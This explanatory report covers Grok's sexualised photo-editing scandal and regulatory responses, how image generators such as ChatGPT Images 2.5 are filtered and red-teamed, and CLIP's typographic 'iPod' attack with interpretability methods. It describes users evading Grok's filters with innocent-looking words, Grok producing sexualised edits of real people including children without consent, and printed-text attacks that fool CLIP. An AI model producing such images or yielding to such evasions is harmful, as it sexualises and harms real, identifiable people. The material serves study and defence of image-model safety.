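Grok's editing feature developed in stages, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). From about April 2025, X users could reply to a photograph, tag the @Grok account and ask for a change. Grok then posted the edited picture in the same public thread. In July, xAI introduced a new model that was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button opened Grok's website, where the user could edit the picture, then download it or post it on X.

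The instruction could be as short as "put her in a bikini". The generator used the photograph and the sentence to make a new picture with different clothes and the same face. Preserving faces is useful for ordinary edits, but here it made the victims easier to recognise.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making such an image used to mean finding a suitable app, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and then publishing it elsewhere. With @Grok, a single public reply did all of this.

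The practice spread quickly in late December. On 28 December, xAI and X began investigating, and the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, estimated to be aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. Use of the feature rose sharply the next day, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing.

Grok had some safeguards, but the companies told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got around them with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". This suggests that the safeguards depended heavily on the wording of requests, and that any checks on the finished pictures were weak. The companies' explanation also doesn't account for why Grok complied with plain requests for bikinis.

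The companies had no process for obtaining consent from the people in the photographs. They argued that users generated the images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes and were responsible for them. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the investigation found the companies had launched the tool without proper safeguards.

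The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

Other claims about the safeguards are still allegations. According to a news report based on internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs suing xAI accuse it of omitting standard protections and of training Grok on CSAM. Researchers could check LAION-5B for abuse images because its list of links was public, but they have no such access to Grok's training data.

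### The estimate of three million images

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. An AI tool identified the sexualised images. The Center used an AI-assisted process to find those of children, then checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18.

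| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total | Range from sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97–3.03 million |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000–28,000 |

The last column is not part of the published estimate. It uses the standard 95% margin for a random sample:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

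Here p is the share and n is the sample size. The margin for children is relatively wide because the estimate depends on only 101 images, each representing about 231 images on X.

Errors by the AI tool add more uncertainty than the sampling does. The tool's F1 score was 95%, but that score doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed images. If all its errors were false alarms, its precision would be 90.5% and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If all were misses, the total would be about 3.3 million. For the figure on children, checking by hand removes false alarms but can't recover images that the AI-assisted process missed, and older teenagers may not look clearly under 18.

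The definition of a sexualised image matters more than either kind of error. An image counted if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, so an ordinary beach picture would count. The researchers didn't see the prompts or the original photographs, so they couldn't tell whether an image was an edited photograph or showed an invented person, whether anyone had consented, or whether the original was already sexualised.

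The figures are therefore not a count of non-consensual images, and later accounts have sometimes overstated them. Vergnolle writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the estimate covers sexualised images that appear to show children, not all of which would meet a legal definition of CSAM. Nor does the estimate contradict Musk's statement on 14 January that he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok, because that statement doesn't cover sexualised images of partly clothed children.

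Other counts support the general scale. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada cites news reports of 1.8 million sexualised images over roughly the same period, which is 40% lower. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. The commissioner took no position on the total but noted that the companies had not denied that there were sexualised images. By 6 March, X had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its separate app and website.

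### Why a text filter can't determine consent or age

The words "put her in a bikini" could accompany a user's own photograph, a picture of a model who has agreed to the edit, a stranger's holiday photograph or a school portrait. A text filter receives only the words, so it has to allow all four requests or block them all. As with joint harm, a classifier needs to process the photograph and the words together.

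Even then, it can only estimate age. Suppose a classifier's estimates are spread around a person's true age with a standard deviation of three years. It would judge a 16-year-old to be 18 or older about 25% of the time. Requiring an estimated age of at least 23 would reduce this to 1%, but it would also reject 84% of 20-year-olds. That would be unacceptable for ordinary portraits but may be reasonable for sexualised edits, because wrongly refusing an adult does far less harm than sexualising a child.

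Consent is harder to judge because the photograph and the instruction may contain no evidence of it. Someone who smiles for a holiday picture has not agreed to appear undressed, and a user who claims to have permission may be lying. The wording of a request can settle the question only when the user admits that there is no consent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok made sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

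A developer that refuses all sexualised edits of photographs of real people doesn't have to determine consent, but adults then can't make such edits to their own pictures. Google had gone further by tuning Gemini to avoid depicting real people at all. Checking the user's face against the uploaded photograph would allow some self-edits, but it wouldn't show whether anyone else had consented.

A general refusal still requires software that can recognise a sexualised result. Fontana and colleagues found that users often worked through small edits to clothing, pose or background, so checking each message separately could miss the direction of the conversation. Comparing the original photograph with the finished picture would be more reliable, and developers can combine this with checks on the prompt.

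### What the limits on Grok achieved

On 9 January, X stopped the @Grok account from making images for users who didn't pay, but anyone could still use the editing button or Grok's website. On 14 January, X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

By 13 and 14 January, the share of sampled images with people in minimal clothing had fallen from over half to nearly 10%, according to AI Forensics figures cited by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The same measure was used for both figures, so they are good evidence of a real decline. Most of the decline came before the 14 January restrictions could have had much effect, so the payment rule, earlier filter changes or bad publicity must have contributed.

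The problem continued on a smaller scale. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and they could analyse 50,041. They used Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, to find requests to sexualise a real person and to compare the pictures before and after the edit. It flagged 2,643 cases in which Grok seemed to have complied. After human annotation, they estimated the number at about 1,500, or 3% of the conversations with images. This suggests that more than 40% of the flags were false alarms, so a service that relied on this check alone would wrongly block many edits.

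The 3% can't be compared with the earlier 65%, because the earlier figure included images of invented people and images made with consent. The 3% could also be too low. The researchers couldn't retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them. If all of those conversations had contained non-consensual sexualised images, the share would have been 5.7%. The study also excludes private use of Grok, where fewer people can see and report the results.

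Most successful requests involved making clothes more revealing (60.4%) or changing them to a sexualised outfit (54.1%), and one request could do both. Only 5.2% involved swimwear. The new restrictions may partly explain this low share, since the study covers only successful requests and Grok may by then have been refusing the most obvious ones. Of the people targeted, 80.9% appeared to be women or girls and 22.7% were private individuals.

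In June, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of safeguards but found that they had not shown the safeguards worked. The companies would need test results to meet this standard, which is higher than just having safeguards.

### National blocks and investigations

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines announced a block on 15 January. All three restored access within about three weeks, the last two after the companies had promised or introduced new protections.

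Canada's investigation has produced the clearest findings. It opened on 15 January, and on 11 June the commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's personal information for sexualised images without valid consent. The companies disagreed but committed to several of the recommended changes. The commissioner still considered the complaint unresolved.

The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. By then X had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. Ofcom considered the fault unrelated to the reports about Grok. It has not yet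 decided whether X broke the law over Grok's images. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission also opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in early 2026, which was still pending on 3 December. French authorities searched X's Paris offices in February as part of a criminal investigation that covers sexual deepfakes and other matters. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March. They allege that a Grok user turned their pictures into abuse images.

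### The EU ban on nudification apps

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM or make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Commission had proposed the amending law in November 2025, before the Grok scandal. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes as global outrage over Grok.

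The ban covers apps built to undress people, as well as systems that companies put on the EU market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A general image generator like Grok could therefore break the law even if its terms of use forbid these edits. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover.

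According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the rule on consent applies to realistic pictures, videos and recordings in which an identifiable person has their intimate parts exposed or takes part in sexually explicit activity. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. An uploaded photograph doesn't show whether any of these conditions are met, so in practice a provider has to refuse the edit or obtain consent separately.

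It is less clear whether the ban covers pictures of people in bikinis or underwear, which made up much of the Grok scandal but may not show intimate parts. Guidelines could clarify this. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another law when it could have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. X already had to assess and reduce risks from services connected to its platform, so earlier enforcement might have limited the harm. But platform law mainly governs services where people share content. For example, Ofcom decided that the UK's equivalent law gave it no jurisdiction over xAI. A ban on the AI systems themselves applies to the developer, even if its app has no connection to a social network.

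Enforcement falls mainly to national authorities. On 3 December, a day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

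## ChatGPT Images 2.5: how an image generator is filtered and tested

OpenAI released its image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026. People were already making more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026). Developers can choose between two versions: Flare, which suits most uses, and Sunburst, which is slower but edits more precisely.

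The new generator is better at keeping the subject of a photograph recognisable, the same ability that made Grok's edits harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing. To prevent them, OpenAI checks the request, then the text and any uploaded pictures together, and then the finished image.

### One edit, three checks

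Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a politician leaving an office and writes "Put handcuffs on him and add two police officers."

A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before anything reaches the generator. It could refuse if the user asked for an image of a fake arrest to publish before an election. It has little reason to refuse the actual sentence, because the same words would be harmless with a photograph of a friend in a costume.

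Next, a safety monitor examines everything that goes into the generator. OpenAI trained this multimodal model to reason about its policies and the intent behind prompts. It could recognise the politician and work out that the edit would fabricate an arrest. This is joint harm, since neither the sentence nor the photograph is a problem alone. The monitor for the previous generator, Images 2.0, also checked text and pictures, but OpenAI now describes analysing the two together to find malicious edits.

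If the request passes, the generator makes the picture and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. Only this check can catch something the generator added that wasn't in the request, such as blood on the man's face. It can also catch a request in coded language that the earlier checks missed, because the picture shows what the words meant.

A check of the picture alone would miss other cases. An unknown man in handcuffs could be an actor in a film, but the user might have written that he was a neighbour they wanted to frame for theft. When neither the words nor the pictures show whether someone consented, as with many of the photographs edited by Grok, all three checks can miss the lack of consent.

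### How much each check adds

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 only as a complete system, but its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) has separate results for the checks on prompts and the checks on pictures. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce prohibited images and let the generator make a picture for each. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times and classified 685 as prohibited by consensus. OpenAI then worked out which of these each check would have caught.

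OpenAI repeated the test in thinking mode, which lets the system reason and search the web before it makes a picture. This mode produced so few prohibited images that OpenAI ran the prompts more than once to collect enough.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
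| Recall of the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited pictures missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the two checks together missed 27 prohibited pictures. The picture check alone would have missed 87. The prompt check alone would have stopped most of the prohibited pictures but missed 156, nearly a quarter of them.

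The filters had lower recall in thinking mode, but users were no more likely to receive a prohibited picture. OpenAI had trained the model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, so there were fewer prohibited pictures for the filters to catch. Those that remained may have been harder to recognise, which would explain the lower recall. Reporting only recall would make thinking mode look less safe than it is.

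### Safe, blocked or shown

For Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts meant to produce prohibited images, but it reported three outcomes. For Sunburst, the generator made a safe image in 77.0% of cases, the filters blocked the request in 21.9%, and the system would have shown the user an unsafe image in 1.09%.

The share of unsafe results that the filters stopped can be estimated as

blocked / (blocked + unsafe shown) = 21.9 / (21.9 + 1.09) = 95%

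The last column of the table applies this formula to each category.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Estimated share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
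| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |
| **All prompts** | **77.0%** | **21.9%** | **1.09%** | **95%** |

"Other" includes religious figures and compromising pictures of real people.

Safety depends on different parts of the system in different categories. The filters stopped nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, so safety in that category depended almost entirely on them. Most prompts about wrongdoing led to a safe image, but the filters stopped only about 78% of the rest. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that nudity is easy to recognize, while an image that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram.

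Some categories are small. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each, but the extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If so, the difference between Sunburst's 0.00% and Images 2.0's 2.56% is a single picture.

Overall, Images 2.0 showed an unsafe image for 1.64% of the prompts, Flare for 1.41% and Sunburst for 1.09%. Neither new version differed significantly from Images 2.0 on this outcome, overall or in any category, so we can't conclude that Images 2.5 is safer. The 1.64% is nearly double the 0.87% from the April test of Images 2.0 in standard mode. The prompts, the grading or the filters must have differed, so figures from the two cards aren't comparable.

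### Why 95% is only a rough guide to recall

In April, OpenAI could calculate recall because the generator had made a picture for every prompt. In September, it counted a prompt as blocked if the filters intervened and no image appeared. Some of those prompts might have led to a harmless picture, so the September count may include false alarms as successful blocks.

False alarms of this kind would not change the estimate much. If a fifth of the blocked prompts would have produced harmless pictures, the overall figure would fall from 95% to 94%. Prohibited pictures that the test counted as safe would matter more. If one in every 100 pictures counted as safe were actually prohibited, the figure would fall from 95% to 92%. OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors but gives no error rate.

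### Ordinary use and harmless requests

OpenAI wrote the test prompts to get past its safeguards, so the results don't show how often ordinary use produces unsafe images. If all 3 billion weekly images came from requests like those in the test, a 1.09% rate would mean about 33 million unsafe images a week. If only one in 10,000 did, it would mean about 3,300. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual proportion of such requests.

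A fixed set of prompts also can't cover attacks that people invent later. Outside researchers obtained prohibited images in June 2026, and OpenAI then said it had added safeguards, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026). Researchers obtained prohibited images again in October, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

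The most important omission is the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that get blocked. OpenAI labels a higher share of blocked prompts as better, but without the over-refusal rate we can't tell how much of the blocking comes from recognising prohibited content and how much from stopping anything that resembles it.

If the filters wrongly blocked 0.1% of 3 billion harmless requests a week, people would lose 3 million pictures. The risk is probably greatest for requests close to a prohibited category, such as swimwear advertisements and medical illustrations. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user in the lingerie and sleepwear industry wrote that the Google image generator of that name had blocked even neutral product pictures. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, so developers need to measure it.

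A suitable test would pair each prohibited request with a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, a request for a graphic injury could be paired with one for stage make-up for a school play, and a request for a sexual image with one for a diagram of a breast examination. Testers could then compare the share blocked in each set across versions to see whether a later version had become better at telling the two apart or only blocked more of both.

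### Exam answers inside a picture

Developers test text models for dangerous knowledge by asking them questions about subjects such as biology and computer security, then grading the answers. An image generator can't reply in text, but it could make a picture of a poster with instructions for making a toxin.

OpenAI adapted its existing tests by telling the image generator to answer each question with a picture containing its written working and a final answer. OpenAI graded only the final answer, using the same criteria as for a text model. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but OpenAI published no scores.

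This method reuses the questions and the marking, so it takes much less work than writing a new exam. But it could underestimate a model's knowledge if the model can't write legibly enough. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists small text and long paragraphs among the weaknesses of Google's generator. Testers should therefore report how many answers were illegible, and perhaps check whether the model can copy out a correct answer.

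A written exam also doesn't measure how useful a diagram would be. For Images 2.0, OpenAI had tested this more directly by requesting pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances, and having a bioweapons expert assess them. The expert judged a few accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, and it kept them for Images 2.5 despite the exam results.

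Those safeguards include a version of OpenAI's biological safety policy adapted from text to images, which the monitor applies to uploaded and generated pictures. Testing the monitor for Images 2.0 still required new examples, so OpenAI assembled 772 pictures that fell into this risk category. It reported that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text filters but gave no figures.

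Google DeepMind used test results from another model to assess Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's most capable model at the time, had not reached any of its critical capability levels, so the company inferred that Flash Image was unlikely to reach them either. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a weaker generator. This is sensible for knowledge, since the generators probably know no more than the larger model, but it doesn't establish whether a clear diagram would help a novice more than a written explanation.

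### C2PA and SynthID

A picture can mislead people long after it leaves the generator, so OpenAI adds two marks that identify where it came from.

C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the image file, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. The record can include who issued it, how the picture was made or edited, and whether AI was used. Software can use the signature to confirm the issuer. But the record is separate from the picture, so taking a screenshot, resizing the image or converting it to another format can remove it.

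SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the pixels. It carries less information than C2PA metadata but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI announced in May, in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it would use both and offer a public tool for detecting them. It extended SynthID to audio in July. C2PA has to be used differently for audio or left out, since the checking service looks for it only in images, according to OpenAI's *Content provenance*.

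Suppose someone takes a screenshot of the fake picture of the politician's arrest and posts it online. The screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, but if the watermark survives, the tool can still identify the picture as OpenAI's. If the tool finds neither mark, the picture could be a real photograph, an OpenAI image that lost both marks, or the work of another company's generator, so the tool doesn't treat a missing mark as evidence that a picture is real.

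Companies don't all use the same watermark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) describes Content Seal, which has its own detection tool. Someone who wants to check an unfamiliar picture may have to try several tools, and none will help if the generator added no watermark. A watermark also doesn't undo the harm of a sexualised image made without consent, because the person in it is still recognisable.

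### Safeguards in other image generators

Some large developers publish much less about their safety tests. Google DeepMind lists data filtering, safety training and product filters for its two Gemini generators, but its cards give no safety results. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes filters for prompts and finished pictures and calls safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version". The *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), which covers an earlier Microsoft generator, gives more detail. Testers attacked that generator across eight categories of harm and found far fewer problems after the developers added safeguards than before. The remaining problems generally took moderate to high effort to reproduce, but Microsoft doesn't say how many there were.

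Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, published more than OpenAI. It also has a harder problem, because people can download some of its models and run them without the company's filters. The company can't recall those copies if someone finds a flaw. It therefore needs to build safeguards into the models.

Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company removed pornography, other nudity and known CSAM from the training data for its FLUX.2 models. It then trained the models further to suppress CSAM and sexual images made without consent, in both new pictures and edits. On its hosted service, it also filters prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images, much as OpenAI does. For the downloadable version, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* says the licence requires users to run filters or review the images by hand, which only works if they comply.

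Black Forest Labs hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test the models with about 3,800 prompts. Some prompts used altered spelling to disguise the request or combined harmless parts into a prohibited picture. Others were requests to undress a person in a photograph or make them look younger. People judged the results. The extra safety training reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and the finished models had fewer than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular downloadable generators.

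This test used human judges and an outside firm, which makes it stronger in some respects than OpenAI's, which relied on automatic grading. But its results are only relative, so a 90% reduction would leave 5% of attacks successful if half had worked before, or 0.5% if 5% had. OpenAI's figures are more informative here because they give the share of prompts that led to an unsafe image. They also cover nine categories of content, while Cinder tested for two kinds of sexual harm. Black Forest Labs gives no over-refusal rate either.

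The test also didn't cover retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. Black Forest Labs expects this to be harder with FLUX.2 than with other models, since the user would have to supply the missing data, expertise and computing power. To check, a tester could retrain several models on the same small set of legal adult images and measure how much training each needs before its safeguards against nudity fail.

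## CLIP and the apple labelled "iPod": explaining what a model used

In March 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP had classified a Granny Smith apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. CLIP is the pair of networks that supplied LLaVA's vision encoder and filtered LAION-5B. The answer alone doesn't show why it was wrong, so finding out requires methods that show which part of an image a model used.

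To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of several captions. It converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(caption i) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the picture and caption i, multiplied by a constant. *Zero-Shot Image Classification with CLIP*, a tutorial for the machine-learning toolkit AutoGluon, ran CLIP on OpenAI's two photographs of the apple with six possible captions.

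| Caption | No label | Label reading "iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| Granny Smith | 99.85% | 2.43% |
| iPod | 0.13% | 97.56% |
| Library, pizza, toaster and dough combined | 0.02% | 0.01% |

The label changed the odds from about 795 to 1 in favour of "Granny Smith" to about 40 to 1 in favour of "iPod". Gizmodo reported that in OpenAI's own test, CLIP was more confident about the iPod than it had been about the apple. The rerun showed the opposite, but it may have used a different version of CLIP or different captions.

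The probabilities only compare the captions on the list, and none of the six was "an apple with a label that says iPod". Captions on the web often repeat text that appears in the picture, so "iPod" is a reasonable match here. In informal tests soon afterwards, more explicit captions corrected the error for a few pictures. But a user who wants to know what the object is still gets the wrong answer.

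### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) traced such errors to individual neurons, the units whose values make up a network's internal vectors. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and Spider-Man, drawings of Spider-Man, and a picture of the word "spider". Another, according to OpenAI, responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The next layers can't distinguish a piggy bank from a row of dollar signs using that neuron's value alone.

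The researchers used these neurons to predict which words would fool the model. They printed short texts over 1,000 photographs and counted how often the top answer changed to the target.

| Text added | Target | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

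The researchers had found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking at what neurons responded to, and "shark" by trying the names of categories. "Meow" worked even though it isn't the name of the target, which is good evidence for the explanation.

However, examining individual neurons only partly explains CLIP's behaviour. Of 50 neurons the researchers sampled, 76% had an understandable meaning, 18% responded to several unrelated things and 6% remained unexplained. OpenAI also found no "San Francisco" neuron, although CLIP can often recognise photographs taken there.

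Labels still mislead newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26%.

### Why a list of influential words misses the label

A common way to explain a text model's answer is to rank the input words by their influence. Software might delete each word in turn and record how much the answer changes. For a film review that the model classified as negative, the ranking might start with "dull" and "overlong".

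For the apple, such a method could rank only the words in the captions. The captions were the same for both photographs, so they can't explain why the answer changed. The word that changed it, "iPod", appeared in the picture as a pattern of pixels, with no token of its own.

Transcribing the label first would add "iPod" to the list of words, but a transcript shows only that the word was in the picture. To show that CLIP used the word, a researcher has to examine or change how the model processes the picture.

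### Heat maps

A heat map colours the regions of a picture that most affected an answer. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the best-known methods. It was designed for convolutional networks, which process an image as a stack of grids called feature maps. Each map has high values where a particular pattern appears. Grad-CAM works in four steps:

1. Run the network on the picture and save the feature maps from a late layer. Call the value of map k at row i and column j Aₖ(i, j).
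2. Choose an answer, such as "iPod", and calculate how much its score y would change if each of these values rose slightly. This is the gradient, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Average the gradients over all Z positions in each map to get the map's weight:

   wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results and replace negative totals with zero:

   heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

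A region is hot if it contains patterns that raise the score of the chosen answer. Software then enlarges the grid and lays it over the photograph.

Suppose one map responds to lettering, with a value of 4 on the label and 0 on the fruit, and another responds to green skin, with 0 on the label and 6 on the fruit. If the maps' weights for "iPod" are 0.5 and −0.3, the heat is 2 on the label and 0 on the fruit. The weights for "Granny Smith" would be different, so the same photograph can produce a different heat map for each answer.

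A heat map of the apple could correctly mark the paper without showing why it mattered. CLIP might have responded to the word, or to a white rectangle that looked like a device. Heat maps are more complicated for vision-language models because their encoders usually produce a sequence of patch vectors, which software has to arrange back into a grid (24 by 24 for LLaVA-1.5), and because each token of a written answer can have its own heat map.

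### Altering the photograph

A more direct method is to change part of the picture and run the model again. The effect of a region is

effect = score with the original picture − score with the altered picture

The two apple photographs are a test of this kind. Removing the label lowers the probability of "iPod" from 97.56% to 0.13%, a difference of 97.4 percentage points, so the label caused the answer. The other captions suggest that the word mattered more than the paper, since "toaster" and "pizza" stayed below 0.01%. But an iPod is also a small rectangular object, so the shape of the paper might have contributed. Further versions of the photograph could separate the possible causes:

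| Version of the photograph | What a high "iPod" score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Apple with blank paper | The paper's shape or colour is enough |
| Apple with "pizza" on the paper | Any writing has this effect, whatever it says |
| Apple with "iPod" written directly on the skin | The word works without the paper |
| The label with no apple | The fruit isn't needed |

Goh and colleagues ran a similar test with printed words. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. With "pizza" printed over the photograph eight times, "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5% and "pizza" got 83.7%.

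When nobody knows which part of a picture matters, software can cover one square at a time and record how the model's output changes. But a grey square makes the picture unusual, and the model may react to the square instead of the missing content. Blurring the region or filling it with a plausible background reduces this problem. Covering a region can also have no effect when another region contains the same information. If the apple had two "iPod" labels, covering only one might change nothing.

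### Swapping internal activations

Altering a picture identifies a cause but not how the model processes it. For that, researchers swap activations, the values inside the network, between two runs:

1. Run the model on the apple without a label and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on the labelled apple.
3. Run the labelled apple again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.
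4. Measure how far the score returns to its value for the unlabelled apple:

   recovery = (swapped − labelled) / (unlabelled − labelled)

A recovery of 1 means the swap removed the label's whole effect, and 0 means it did nothing. Repeating the swap at every layer and position produces a map of where the information is in each layer. Only swaps at the label should matter in an early layer, while in a late layer, swapping the vector that summarises the whole picture should be enough to remove the effect.

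*Dyslexify* (2025) printed wrong names over photographs and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the printed word from CLIP's summary vector. At the last layer, the probes were over 99% accurate in every version of CLIP tested. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the study then located the parts of the late layers that carry the written word into the summary vector. Switching these parts off reduced the errors caused by the printed words, which shows that CLIP had been using them.

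Training can also weaken the effect of writing in an image. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) used 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels. CLIP identified 49.4% of the objects, while a version trained to ignore spelling identified 77.2%.

Swapping works best when two inputs differ in only one detail. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) built such pairs to study joint harm. The safe and unsafe versions differ in one word of the request or one small region of the image. Each image pair also has a question to test whether the model can detect the change.

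In the three models the researchers tested, most failures happened after the model had detected the hazard. This is stronger evidence than VLSU's separate grades for whole images and texts. A correct reply to a direct question doesn't prove that the model used the detail when it judged safety, so the researchers also swapped vectors at the changed region, in the text after it and at the last position. They found that the verdict forms in three stages.

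### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Goh and colleagues found one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small network that rewrites an internal vector x as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x′ = Vf + c

Here f is the list of feature strengths, x′ is the reconstructed vector, and W, V, b and c are learned numbers. Training minimises

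loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the original vector and the reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the pictures that activate each feature most, name it, and change its strength to see whether the model's output changes in the way they would expect from the name.

The method came from work on text models and needs new training on image vectors, because the features of one network don't fit another. Pach and colleagues applied it to CLIP in 2025 and found that the features were more specific than individual neurons. Changing a feature in CLIP also changed what LLaVA wrote about a picture.

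It might still fail to explain the apple. A feature for "iPod" could respond to both the device and the written word, as the Spider-Man neuron does. Its name would then be correct, but its activity wouldn't show which was in the picture. A researcher would have to check which patches activated it or look at an earlier layer. The reconstruction also loses some information, which may include whatever caused the answer.

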